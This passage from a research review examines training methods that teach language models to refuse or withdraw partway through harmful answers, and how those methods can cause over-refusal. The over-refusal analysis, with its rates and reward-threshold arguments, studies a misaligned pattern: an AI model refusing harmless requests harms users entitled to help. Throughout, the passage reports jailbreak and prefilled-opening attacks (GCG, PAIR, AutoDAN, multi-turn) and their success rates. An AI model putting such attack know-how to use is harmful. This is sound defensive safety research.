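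C2-Syn isn't meant to include harmless requests, but its filter probably let some through because it checked for a question word and an unsafe answer, not for whether the request was harmful. One printed example asks how to have an abortion without the father knowing, which is a lawful medical question in many places, yet the ranking puts the full refusal first.

We don't know how this affected responses to ordinary users' requests, because none of the ten benchmarks consists of harmless questions that look dangerous. Two papers give reason to expect some over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful requests, which models learn to associate with refusing. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of gradients, where an update on a harmful request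 also strengthens the preference for refusing a similar harmless one.

The random choice among 16 phrases was meant to keep the models from relying on one of them, but the source of a refusal's text may matter as much as its variety. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of preferred answer in safety pairs. Refusals written by people were improbable under the report's model, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself, prompted by an instruction, had neither effect. In C2-Syn, Llama 2 wrote everything after the fixed phrase, so the text suits Llama 2 better than it suits Qwen2.

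*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly criticises ordinary safety pairs for reinforcing refusals the model would rarely produce. Its method chooses the preferred answer from candidates close to the model's natural output, weighing helpfulness as well as safety. The same idea could improve C2-Syn. A trainer could sample several continuations after each cut and keep the one that turns away from the harmful answer most usefully, for instance by explaining how to recognise a scam.

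### Recovery examples without a ranking

When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2, they taught recovery by imitation instead. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal r and a harmful answer h from a version of Llama 2 Chat whose safeguards they had removed. The training loss was

−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h),

with k = 0 half the time and k between 1 and 100 otherwise. The model learns to write the refusal after the harmful opening but not to write the opening itself. The joins are crude: in one example, an instruction to gather phosphorus runs straight into "I cannot fulfill your request". Each batch also mixed 16 of these examples with 64 harmless requests, answered by the original model, to keep its normal behaviour in place.

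After this training, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% to 3% with 5 tokens supplied, and from 56% to 3% with 20. A GPT-3.5 model wrote the test openings, so the improvement wasn't tied to one model's way of writing harmful text. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores on five other benchmarks changed by 1.3 points or less. These tests don't measure over-refusal either.

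The loss does not explicitly favor earlier stops, but a model that learns to stop at any position will stop early anyway because it reaches the early positions first. If it has an even chance of stopping at each of C2-Syn's four cuts, it stops at the first cut half the time, and only one answer in 16 gets past all four. Ranking earlier stops above later ones may therefore add little beyond teaching the model that stopping is better than continuing.

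To find out, someone would need to train one model on C2-Syn's stops with the complete harmful answer always as the worse response, and another on the full ranking. Comparing the published results can't settle the question because the two teams used different data and tests. The training method also affects how models compute refusals internally. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found this after training three models to refuse by plain imitation, by imitation of written reasoning, and with a preference method called ORPO. None of the three gave refusals that were robust, left general ability intact and could be corrected with small edits.

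### Weighting tokens by position

DPO gives every token the same weight. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply the term for the token at position t by γᵗ, so later tokens count for less. They had noticed that DPO changes early tokens most and that models already predict late tokens with high confidence. The same pattern led Qi and colleagues to train later positions harder, but Shao and colleagues concluded that training should concentrate on the beginning.

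Giving earlier tokens more weight appears to improve chat quality. With γ = 0.98, Gemma 2 9B won 66.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 56.7% with ordinary DPO. Weights that grew with position did worse than equal weights. The experiments didn't test safety or whether models stop partway through a harmful answer.

This weighting would work against recovery if applied to C2-Syn. The terms for a shared opening would still cancel, because both answers have the same weight at the same position. But if two answers diverge after 100 tokens, γ¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so the first push towards stopping is about an eighth as strong as the push towards refusing at the start. After 200 tokens it is less than a fiftieth as strong. The weaker push would also fade more slowly, so very long training could make up some of the difference. A simpler fix is to start the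 decay where the two answers diverge, so that the words that begin the stop get the most weight, however late they come.

### Separating the refusal from the harmful answer

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is a poor way to teach refusals at all. It stops pushing once the gap between the two answers is large enough, and it can widen the gap by making the harmful answer less probable without making the refusal more probable. Their alternative, DOOR, adds two separate losses:

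−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h) − (2/β) log σ( −β log[π(h|x)/π₀(h|x)] ).

The first term is the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used. It makes the refusal more probable, and this effect doesn't depend on what happens to the harmful answer. The second term makes the harmful answer less probable.

A variant called W-DOOR also gives each token of the refusal its own weight, (π*/π₀)^(1/τ), where π* is a model already trained with DPO and τ = 5. A token that DPO made 32 times more probable gets a weight of 2, and a token whose probability didn't change gets a weight of 1. This gives more weight to words such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal, wherever they occur.

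Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on supplied openings and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | Harmful after supplied opening, Llama 3 8B | Harmful after supplied opening, Gemma 2 2B | XSTest refusals, Llama 3 8B | XSTest refusals, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 34.6% | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
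| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 0.5% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

Training on plain recovery examples beat DPO in every column, and DOOR did only slightly better than that training. Adding harmful openings to the DPO data helped, but less than it helped imitation. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned refusal words a lower probability than the original model did.

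This can be true even though Xu and colleagues found a rise in refusal words after DPO, because the two measurements are quite different. Xu and colleagues measured eight words at a single position, while this measurement covers whole refusals over the first 100 tokens. A model can become more likely to begin some refusal while the particular refusals in its training data become less likely. C2-Syn also has many more pairs whose responses diverge in the middle of an answer.

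The XSTest refusal rate was 41% before any added training, which is suspiciously high for harmless requests, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Recovery examples lowered refusals by one or two points, while W-DOOR raised them by two or three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the random cut caused the increase, since some openings are still harmless where the refusal begins. C2-Syn's cut after one fifth has the same problem. In the phone script, that cut teaches the model to break off after "Sure, here is a script", and the model might do the same when asked for a film script. On Gemma, XSTest refusals didn't rise with longer training.

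### When nobody supplies the opening

All the direct evidence of recovery in these experiments comes from tests that supplied the start of the model's answer. Recovery training also helped against jailbreaks that leave the model to write its whole answer, which are closer to ordinary use, but the reason for the improvement is less clear. Qi and colleagues sampled answers to each harmful request under 49 randomness settings and kept the most harmful one. Recovery training cut the share of requests with a harmful result from 55% to 11% on one set of requests and from 84% to 1% on another. Either more refusals at the first token or more recoveries later could have produced these drops, and half of the training examples taught refusal at the first token.

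The examples from C2-Syn suggest that the trained model refuses from the first token. Xu and colleagues print the trained Llama 2's replies to one GCG, one PAIR and one AutoDAN prompt, and all three begin with "I cannot fulfill your request". In the AutoDAN case, before training, the model agreed to explain how to hack a government database, then declined to do so. Training replaced this mid-answer stop with an immediate refusal, which is a better response to a harmful request but not an improvement in recovery.

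Gains on supplied openings also carry over poorly to conversations that gradually turn harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested dialogues of up to ten turns that begin innocently. On Llama 3, W-DOOR lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 52% to 45%, whereas it lowered the rate for supplied openings from 55% to 3%. On Gemma, the success rate of the multi-turn attacks fell further, from 55% to 35%. The researchers attribute the weak transfer partly to the lack of long conversations in the training data.

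A test of ordinary use would have to report both how often the model begins a harmful answer and how often it abandons one it has begun. Suppose a model begins harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and finishes them for 6%, so it abandons four in ten. If training lowers these figures to 1% and 0.6%, harmful answers become ten times rarer, but the model is no better at stopping, because it still abandons four in ten.

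## Reinforcement learning experiments: rewarding recovery and withdrawal

In the preference experiments, someone had prepared the harmful text in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training, so it can practise abandoning its own harmful text. Two recent methods reward this. RLBF (reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback) gives the model a command that deletes its most recent text and rewards the model for using it well. RECAP starts the model partway through bad reasoning and rewards a good final answer. Both changed how models behave late in an answer, although neither gives a higher reward for recovering sooner.

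### From a reset token to partial deletion

The first version of withdrawal let a model retract everything it had written so far, but not just part of it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave two models a special reset token. When a model writes this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so the model can use it in the second attempt.

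The models first imitated examples in which an unsafe opening led to a reset and a safe reply. They then trained on preference pairs. Some pairs favored an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply over the complete unsafe answer. Others favored an uninterrupted safe answer over one that reset partway and then turned unsafe. Imitation alone did little, and Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 harmful test requests. After preference training, it reset on 50% and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with about 5% for a model trained on the same data without the reset token. Gemma 2 2B gave unsafe answers to 6% with the token and 11% without it.

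These figures imply that many resets were needless. If only 5% of answers would have been unsafe without a reset, at most about a tenth of the resets can have prevented an unsafe answer, unless the training also made the first drafts worse. In one printed example, the model refuses by quoting the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, resets, and refuses again in plainer words. On the harmful test requests, resetting delayed the first useful text by about a second on average. None of the preference pairs compared an early reset with a late one.

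Discarding the whole answer makes sense for a phone script, but not for a long, useful answer with one bad sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to flag the bad passage, copy it out, write a replacement and carry on. The models learned purely by imitation, from 128,000 generated question-and-answer pairs. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 answers with harmful text planted partway through, much like the training examples. It continued harmfully 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a version trained to reset and 52% for the ordinary model.

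*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) also deletes only part of an answer, but without the copying. The model writes two special tokens, one naming the type of harm and one giving a number, X. Software then removes the last X tokens from the user's copy, and the model continues from there. In the phone-script example, the model could write the background on fraud, start on the words of the call, withdraw them, and then explain how to recognise such calls. The user would see only the background and the advice, if the service held the text back long enough.

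The training again begins with imitation. A model trained on BSAFE's generated examples had given worse answers, winning only 28% of comparisons with an ordinary model. For RLBF, Sel and colleagues took good answers from the model they were training and inserted harmful passages at random but plausible places. The model learned to withdraw each passage and resume the original answer, which raised the win rate to 49%.

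In the second stage, the model trains with GRPO on answers it writes itself. A language model acting as a critic checks each answer for harmful passages, and the answer gets one score at the end. An imitation term with a weight of 0.1 also keeps the model training on the first-stage examples.

### What the RLBF reward encourages

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing harmful and withdrew nothing | +1 |
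| Wrote something harmful and withdrew nothing | −1 |
| Withdrew harmless text | −0.5 |
| Withdrew harmful text and left a safe, coherent, useful answer | +1 |
| Withdrew harmful text but left an unsafe, incoherent or useless answer | −0.2 |

Under these rules, a late apology still earns −1, and it didn't help with the harmless-or-harmful judge either, but a late withdrawal can earn +1. The model's choices after the script therefore still affect the score, and in Young's terms the harm horizon moves to the end of the answer.

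Whether withdrawing pays depends on how likely the passage is to be harmful. Call that probability p. If the model leaves the passage in and the rest of the answer is safe, its expected reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

Suppose 90% of repairs succeed. Withdrawing a harmful passage then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.88 on average, and withdrawing a harmless one earns −0.5. The expected reward for withdrawing is

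0.88p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.38p − 0.5.

The expected rewards are equal at p = 1.5/3.38, or about 0.44, and above that withdrawing has the higher expected reward. Even if every repair failed, this would still be true once p exceeded about 0.65, because a reward of −0.2 is much better than −1.

This calculation assumes that the model must decide now, but it can also keep writing and decide later. Suppose one more sentence would make clear whether the passage is harmful. If the passage is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, waiting keeps the model from withdrawing it and earns +1 instead of −0.5, a gain of 1.5. If repairs work just as well later, waiting loses no reward when the passage is harmful, so at p = 0.44 it raises the expected reward from 0.11 to 0.95. The reward therefore favours waiting until the model is certain, even though in a phone script the sentence that makes the harm clear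 may be the one that asks for the password.

The reward for a withdrawal is the same after ten harmful tokens as after 300, though some other pressures favor withdrawing early. To withdraw a long passage, the model has to estimate its length correctly, and leaving the passage half deleted would earn −0.2. A model deep in a harmful answer may also fail to withdraw at all.

A repaired answer also receives the same reward as one that was never harmful. RLBF avoids the recovery-bonus problem, since writing harmful text first never raises the reward above +1. However, when 90% of repairs succeed, the expected reward for a clean answer is only 0.12 higher than for a harmful start followed by a withdrawal, and this difference disappears as repairs improve.

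A measurement of efficiency gives a rough idea of how long the models wait before withdrawing text. BSAFE copies out the passage it deletes and RLBF doesn't, so the extra tokens in BSAFE's format should roughly equal the length of the passage. When Sel and colleagues converted RLBF's corrections to that format, the corrections grew by 79 tokens on average. The average withdrawn passage was therefore about 60 words, enough for a good part of a phone script. After imitation alone, the difference was 75 tokens, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have shortened the passages, though the two models may have withdrawn text from different answers. Hosted models typically take about three seconds to write that much text, so a service would have to hold text back for roughly that long.

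### How much withdrawal helped

Sel and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on harmful queries from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. In a second test, they planted harmful text in the middle of the answer. The table gives the share of harmful results across the five models.

| Training | Ordinary harmful queries | Harmful text planted midway |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 24–28% | 68–81% |
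| Reinforcement learning without withdrawal | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Withdrawal taught by imitation | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Imitation was enough to teach the model to abandon harmful text that someone else had written, probably because the planted passages resembled the training examples. Reinforcement learning was needed when the model wrote the whole answer itself, which is the more realistic case.

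Reinforcement learning without withdrawal improved on instruction tuning by only two to four points here, which seems surprisingly little. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers to harmful requests from 58% to 97%. RLBF's training requests may have been mostly harmless, since the critic's instructions describe most of them that way. A baseline trained on more harmful requests might have narrowed the gap.

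Sel and colleagues also stopped a trained model from writing the withdrawal tokens. Its share of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 22% for reinforcement learning without withdrawal. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model begins a harmful answer 18% of the time and withdraws about 17 in 18 of them. The researchers suggest that RLBF also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text, but the gap between 22% and 18% suggests that any such effect is small. The 18% may somewhat overstate how often the model normally begins a harmful answer, because a model that has learned to rely on withdrawal may behave worse without it.

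When they blocked withdrawal only in the middle of the answer, the harmful share was 7%. Withdrawals in the middle therefore mattered, but the 7% figure doesn't show how many withdrawals normally happen there. A model that can't withdraw in the middle may withdraw later instead, and the test counts a late withdrawal as a success.

The method didn't need a very accurate critic. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 test cases, but models trained with a critic that was only 82% accurate still gave harmful answers to just 2–4% of ordinary harmful queries. Each test case has a severity rating, which suggests that all 100 contained a violation, so these accuracy figures are probably of little use for judging how often the critics raise false alarms.

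RLBF also reduced the success rate of the GCG jailbreak. The attack succeeded 4.7% and 4.3% of the time on two sets of requests, compared with 65.6% and 36.5% for the instruction-tuned models. A version also designed to suppress the withdrawal tokens was no more successful.

General ability was almost unchanged, with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B staying within 0.3 points of their original scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The training has some protection against over-refusal, because the critic is instructed to correct refusals of normal questions and the reward penalises needless withdrawals. But Sel and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous, so we don't know how well this protection works.

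The critic also flags a broad range of content as harmful. One of its example corrections takes a sentence that describes a good leader as a man and changes "man" to "person". A model trained on many such corrections may become good at removing stray remarks from useful answers, which is a different skill from abandoning an answer whose whole purpose is harmful.

### RECAP: practice in recovering from bad reasoning

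Peng and colleagues had tested reasoning models by giving them reasoning borrowed from another model, and found that they tended to follow it. RECAP uses the same setup for training and adds no new command. The main experiments used 5,000 requests: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones meant to counter over-refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the model's reasoning began with 500 words that the model didn't write.

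These opening words always lead towards the wrong response. For harmful requests, they come from a weakly aligned model and lead towards compliance. For harmless requests, they come from a copy of that model that the researchers had made overcautious, and they lead towards refusal. In one example, the user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the supplied reasoning describes the request as unsafe. To score well, the model has to reject that reasoning and explain how to stop the program. A model that learned to refuse after any supplied opening would do badly on the harmless requests.

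The reward depends only on the final answer. Answers to harmful requests are scored by a safety model, answers to harmless requests are scored for compliance, and mathematics answers are scored for correctness. Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the loss covers only the tokens after the supplied opening.

The table compares RECAP with ordinary DAPO on the same requests for two DeepSeek-series models. XSTest and the harmless part of FORTRESS both measure over-refusal.

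| Test | 8B model, DAPO → RECAP | 14B model, DAPO → RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 96.8% → 99.7% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| Safe answers after unsafe supplied reasoning | 79.2% → 98.7% | 80.5% → 98.1% |
| Safe answers to WildJailbreak prompts | 72.9% → 88.8% | 77.6% → 91.7% |
| Safe answers to FORTRESS jailbreaks | 68.9% → 86.8% | 67.9% → 80.2% |
| Helpful answers on XSTest | 78.0% → 91.9% | 96.8% → 96.8% |
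| Helpful answers on harmless FORTRESS requests | 82.8% → 91.8% | 95.0% → 97.6% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 82.2% → 83.6% | 88.8% → 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.7% → 93.7% | 97.2% → 97.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 66.7% → 70.0% | 86.7% → 86.7% |

The jailbreak tests supplied no reasoning, so the training carried over to answers that the model wrote in full. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model was helpful on 90% of XSTest requests. That fell to 78% after ordinary DAPO and was 92% after RECAP. Mathematics scores hardly changed; the difference on AIME is one problem in 30.

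The choice of safety score also affected over-refusal. When the researchers replaced the graded score with a harmless-or-harmful label, the model trained with ordinary DAPO was helpful on 89% of XSTest requests instead of 78%. RECAP still did better, at 95%, but changing the score alone recovered most of the helpfulness that ordinary training had lost.

### Why a final score can teach a late turn

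RECAP can teach late recovery without a token-level reward because it compares only what the model writes after a bad start. Suppose the model writes four continuations from the same 500 words of unsafe reasoning about the phone script. Two turn back and refuse, and two write the script. As before, every token in a continuation gets the same advantage, here +1 for the refusals and −1 for the scripts. The loss excludes the shared opening, so training makes the model more likely to turn back from that point.

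How strongly training pushes the model to turn back depends on the same three factors as in gradient theory. As the model learns to refuse early, it normally becomes less likely to reach the point where it must turn back or continue, but supplying the opening of the harmful answer keeps that probability at 1 throughout training.

The difference in expected harm also stays large because the judge scores only the final answer. No matter how harmful the first 500 words are, the final answer can still be safe, so the text hasn't reached the harm horizon. If the judge also marked the reasoning as harmful, all four continuations would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The drawback is that the model isn't penalized for harmful details in the reasoning, which matters wherever users can read it.

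The remaining factor is p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of turning back. If the model turned back only 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 continuations would contain no recovery, and DAPO would discard them. In a similar test before training, RECAP's models gave safe final answers 45% and 49% of the time after unsafe reasoning, close to the 50% at which p(1 − p) is largest. RECAP may work less well on a model that almost never recovers.

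*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics by having the model continue from the openings of wrong answers. One version picks openings from which the model succeeds about half the time.

Peng and colleagues also tried training with openings that contained safe reasoning. The resulting model gave safe answers on WildJailbreak only 34% of the time, compared with 63% when trained without openings and 90% when trained with unsafe ones. Perhaps nearly every continuation of a safe opening scores well. The scores in a group would then barely differ, leaving the model little to learn from, which would explain why it ended up not far above the 24% it scored before training.

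### How many openings, and how long

In further experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests that came with an opening and the length of those openings. They left out the mathematics problems and supplied no openings for harmless requests.

| Setting | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No openings | 69% | 90% |
| 25% of harmful requests | 67% | 96% |
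| 50% | 79% | 92% |
| 75% | 86% | 91% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 100 words | 74% | 92% |
| 300 words | 79% | 92% |
| 500 words | 84% | 91% |
| 700 words | 81% | 87% |

Safety on WildJailbreak was highest when 75% of harmful requests had openings, and when the openings were 500 words long. It probably declined at 100% because the model got no practice in starting its own reasoning about a harmful request. The decline at 700 words is less certain, because safety on the FORTRESS jailbreaks rose from 83% to 86%. Helpfulness fell as the share of requests with openings rose from 25% to 100%, and it also fell with the longest openings.

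Longer openings give the model practice in turning back later, and that practice helped for openings of up to 500 words. These experiments varied where the model had to start recovering, but the reward for recovering was the same however long the model took.

### How soon RECAP models turn back

Peng and colleagues recorded the point at which a RECAP model first questioned its reasoning after being given an unsafe opening. They divided the model's own reasoning into quarters and found that 31% of these points fell in the first quarter, 32% in the second, 25% in the third and 12% in the last. They take this spread as evidence that the model does more than detect where the supplied text ends.

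That seems right, but it also means more than a third of the doubts came in the second half of the reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning after such openings, so a doubt in the second half would come at least 100 tokens after the opening. Without the same figures for ordinary DAPO, we can't tell whether RECAP made the model turn back earlier or only more often. RECAP did make doubts more common when nobody supplied an opening, with models questioning their reasoning in 74% of WildJailbreak cases, compared with 44% for DAPO.

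The researchers also replaced all the reasoning with unsafe text, so that the model had to write its final answer at once. The two RECAP models still answered safely 98% and 96% of the time, compared with 70% and 73% for the DAPO models. RECAP therefore taught the models, at least in part, to refuse at the start of the final answer regardless of the reasoning before it. This is a late stop if we count from the start of the reasoning, but an immediate one if we count from the start of the answer.

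### Training on the model's own mistakes

RECAP's openings come from other models, so they may differ from the mistakes the trained model would make itself. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects openings from the model's own reasoning during training. A classifier checks the reasoning token by token. If it flags two tokens in a row, the researchers cut the reasoning at the first flagged token, and the model later has to continue from there. This gives the model practice in turning back at the first sign of harm. But the reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer, so, as in RECAP, it is no lower when the model turns back later.

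They compared the method with DAPO and RECAP on three models, using the same 3,000 training requests.

| Model | Safe on WildJailbreak: DAPO / RECAP / Self-ReSET | Helpful on XSTest: DAPO / RECAP / Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 70.5% / 74.9% / 91.3% | 95.2% / 94.0% / 96.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 87.8% / 93.0% / 94.6% | 91.2% / 94.4% / 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% / 80.2% / 95.1% | 98.5% / 96.2% / 96.4% |

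RECAP's advantage is much smaller here than in Peng and colleagues' experiments. On WildJailbreak it leads DAPO by about five points on two models and trails on the third, and it gains on XSTest for only one model. Some of the training requests came from WildJailbreak's training set, which may be why DAPO did so well on the 8-billion-parameter model. RECAP may therefore help most when ordinary training hasn't covered the kind of attack in the test.

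Self-ReSET did better than RECAP on all three models, which suggests that a model learns more from its own mistakes than from mistakes supplied to it. Recovery was still poor when the harm was hard to see. In a test where harmful intent gradually enters reasoning that seems careful, the two DeepSeek models answered safely only 24% and 37% of the time after training with Self-ReSET, and 2% and 11% after RECAP.

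### The missing comparison: a charge for delay

RLBF shows that a model can learn to undo harmful text when it can still earn reward by repairing its answer. RECAP shows that a model can learn recovery through a final score if training has it continue from a point after the mistake. Testing whether rewarding earlier stops makes models stop earlier would require an experiment that changes only the penalty for delay.

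The closest existing test is by Agarwal and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter agent using a pairwise judge meant to favour an early refusal over a late abort. For comparison, they trained the agent with a judge that gave each run a single absolute score. The agent refused 87% of harmful tasks with the pairwise judge and 79% with the absolute one, and its average harm scores were 0.09 and 0.14 respectively. The researchers attribute the improvement to the pairwise judge's sensitivity to timing. But comparing runs also changes how noisy the reward is and how it ranks runs on everything else, and the results don't show at which step the agent refused.

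*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) offers a simple starting point for a cleaner test. It gives a reasoning model a token that ends the answer immediately for a fixed reward, and trainers set that reward to control how often the model quits. A model that continues can still quit later for the same reward, so quitting now is never better than waiting unless trainers penalize delay.

One could take an RLBF model after the imitation stage and train three copies of it with the same requests and the same critic:

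1. The first copy gets the original reward, so a good repair earns +1.
2. The second earns 1 − n/400 for a good repair, where n is the number of harmful tokens it wrote before withdrawing them, with a minimum of 0.5.
3. The third earns a fixed amount for a good repair, equal to the second copy's average.

The third copy is needed because the delay penalty also lowers the overall reward for repairs, which by itself discourages the model from starting a harmful answer. If the second copy withdraws after fewer harmful tokens than the third, the penalty for delay is the likely reason.

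With this delay penalty, withdrawing after 20 harmful tokens earns 0.95 and withdrawing after 200 earns 0.5. If another 25-token sentence would settle whether a passage is harmful, waiting for it lowers the reward for withdrawing by about 0.06 but has an expected gain of 1.5(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability that the passage is harmful. Withdrawing at once is therefore best only when the model is about 96% sure, and the −0.5 for needless withdrawals affects timing more than the delay penalty does. The delay penalty also raises the break-even probability for withdrawing after 200 harmful tokens from 0.44 to 0.51, so a penalty meant to produce earlier withdrawals could reduce the number of late ones.

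GRPO's normalisation could give a small timing penalty a large effect later in training. Suppose all four answers in a group are good repairs and earn 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Their advantages would be about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, as large as in a group that mixes safe and harmful answers. Without the penalty, all four would earn 1 and the model would learn nothing from them. With it, the model would keep learning about timing after it had learned to repair its answers, but the effect might be too strong.

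The same test would work with RECAP if the penalty counted only harmful tokens the model wrote after the supplied opening. In either version, the researchers should report how many harmful tokens come before the model abandons an answer, separately for supplied openings and for answers the model began itself. They should also report how often the model begins harmful answers, how often it abandons them, and how often it refuses a harmless request or withdraws an answer to one.

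## Whether rewarding early stops teaches reflexive refusal

A penalty for delay, like the one in the proposed RLBF experiment, might teach a model to refuse by reflex as well as to stop early. Refusing at the first token avoids the penalty entirely, so the model may learn to refuse requests that merely resemble dangerous ones, without working out whether they are harmful.

A user who asks for a phone script in which the caller pretends to work for a bank may be planning a theft, or may be a teacher preparing a fraud-awareness class for pensioners. A model that refuses reflexively would refuse the request in either case.

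### When refusing at once is the best choice

Let p be the probability that the request is harmful. A useful answer to a harmless request is worth b, and refusing is worth 0. Writing one more segment would reveal which kind of request it is, at a cost d if it is harmful. A model that writes the segment and then does the right thing earns, on average,

(1 − p)b − pd.

Refusing at once is best only if this is negative, which means

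d > b(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.3 and b = 1, the threshold is 2.33, so one segment of harm would have to cost more than twice what a useful answer is worth. We can also solve for p, which gives immediate refusal as the best choice when p is above b/(b + d). With a penalty of 0.2 per harmful segment, that is 0.83. A modest reward for stopping sooner therefore shouldn't make first-token refusal the best response to most ambiguous requests. (A fixed cost per token moves the threshold towards refusal, because it lowers the value of a long, useful answer.)

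Avoiding reflexive refusal depends on having harmless requests in the training data. If every training request is harmful, as C2-Syn's were meant to be, then p = 1 and any positive d makes immediate refusal best. The same is true if the judge scores only safety, because b is then 0.

The calculation also changes if the segment reveals little. Suppose that after one segment the model recognizes a harmful request with probability t and wrongly stops a harmless one with probability f. Finishing a harmful answer costs a further D. Writing the segment is then worth

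(1 − p)(1 − f)b − p[d + (1 − t)D].

With p = 0.3, b = 1, d = 0.5 and D = 4.5, a segment that always settles the question is worth 0.55. One that exposes 80% of harmful requests, with false alarms on 10% of harmless ones, is worth 0.21. If it exposes fewer than about 64%, refusing at once is better, even though the segment does little harm. When the signal is weak, the harm of the whole answer matters more, because the model will often go on to write it.

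In an ordinary chat, writing a segment of the answer may not reveal much, because the model already has the whole request and its own words add no facts about the user. Writing can still give the model more steps of computation, and harm may be easier to recognize once it is written out. But a reasoning model can get the same benefit by thinking before it answers. If the judge scores only the final answer, d is close to zero for this thinking, which is worthwhile unless the request is almost certainly harmful. A chatbot can also ask the user what the script is for.

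GRPO can shift the threshold, because dividing by each group's standard deviation removes the sizes of b and d. Suppose the model can't yet tell the thief's request from the teacher's. Half its answers to each refuse at once, and the other half write one segment, then correctly stop for the thief or continue for the teacher. In the thief's group, the rewards are 0 for refusing at once and −d for waiting, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether d is 0.2 or 20. In the teacher's group, the rewards are 0 and b, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training therefore favors refusing at once whenever more than half of such requests are harmful. With b = 1 and d = 0.2, it would do so when 60% are harmful, even though waiting earns 0.28 more reward on average.

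The division can also make a model too bold if d is large and p is below one half. Leaving out the division would restore the original threshold. This is a prediction from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Reflexive refusal may also be hard to unlearn. If a model refuses a harmless request 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain only refusals, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

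### Over-refusal without any reward for timing

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these, plus 200 unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench has about 81,000, sorted by the kind of harm they resemble, and many papers use a hard subset of 1,320. One OR-Bench request is for a way to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. FalseReject has a test set of about 1,100. A judge can grade each answer to these as a direct refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance.

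Over-refusal rates can change a lot depending on how a study counts partial answers. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while the model runs. On 318 FalseReject requests, an adjusted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied fully with 61% and partially with another 33%. Its over-refusal rate is 39% if partial help counts as a refusal and 6% if it doesn't.

Strengthening refusal can cause over-refusal even without training. In the same Qwen model, a simpler adjustment that amplifies refusal cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14%, but also cut full compliance with harmless ones from 56% to 38%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of such adjustments and found that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The gap between them was widest at moderate strengths and closed as the strength increased further.

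Standard preference training can have a similar effect. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They compared DPO with three other losses. SafeDPO requires a wider gap between the two answers when only one is safe, IPO targets a fixed gap, and Suan is their own loss. The table averages the results over the eight models.

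| Training | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 4% | 2% | 40% |
| DPO | 25% | 32% | 5% |
| SafeDPO | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| IPO | 7% | 4% | 26% |
| Suan | 7% | 4% | 12% |

None of these losses rewards an earlier stop, yet DPO made the models refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in XSTest and a third of those in OR-Bench. So if a model over-refuses after DPO training on ranked stops, the ranking may not be the cause.

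Suan's loss for one pair is

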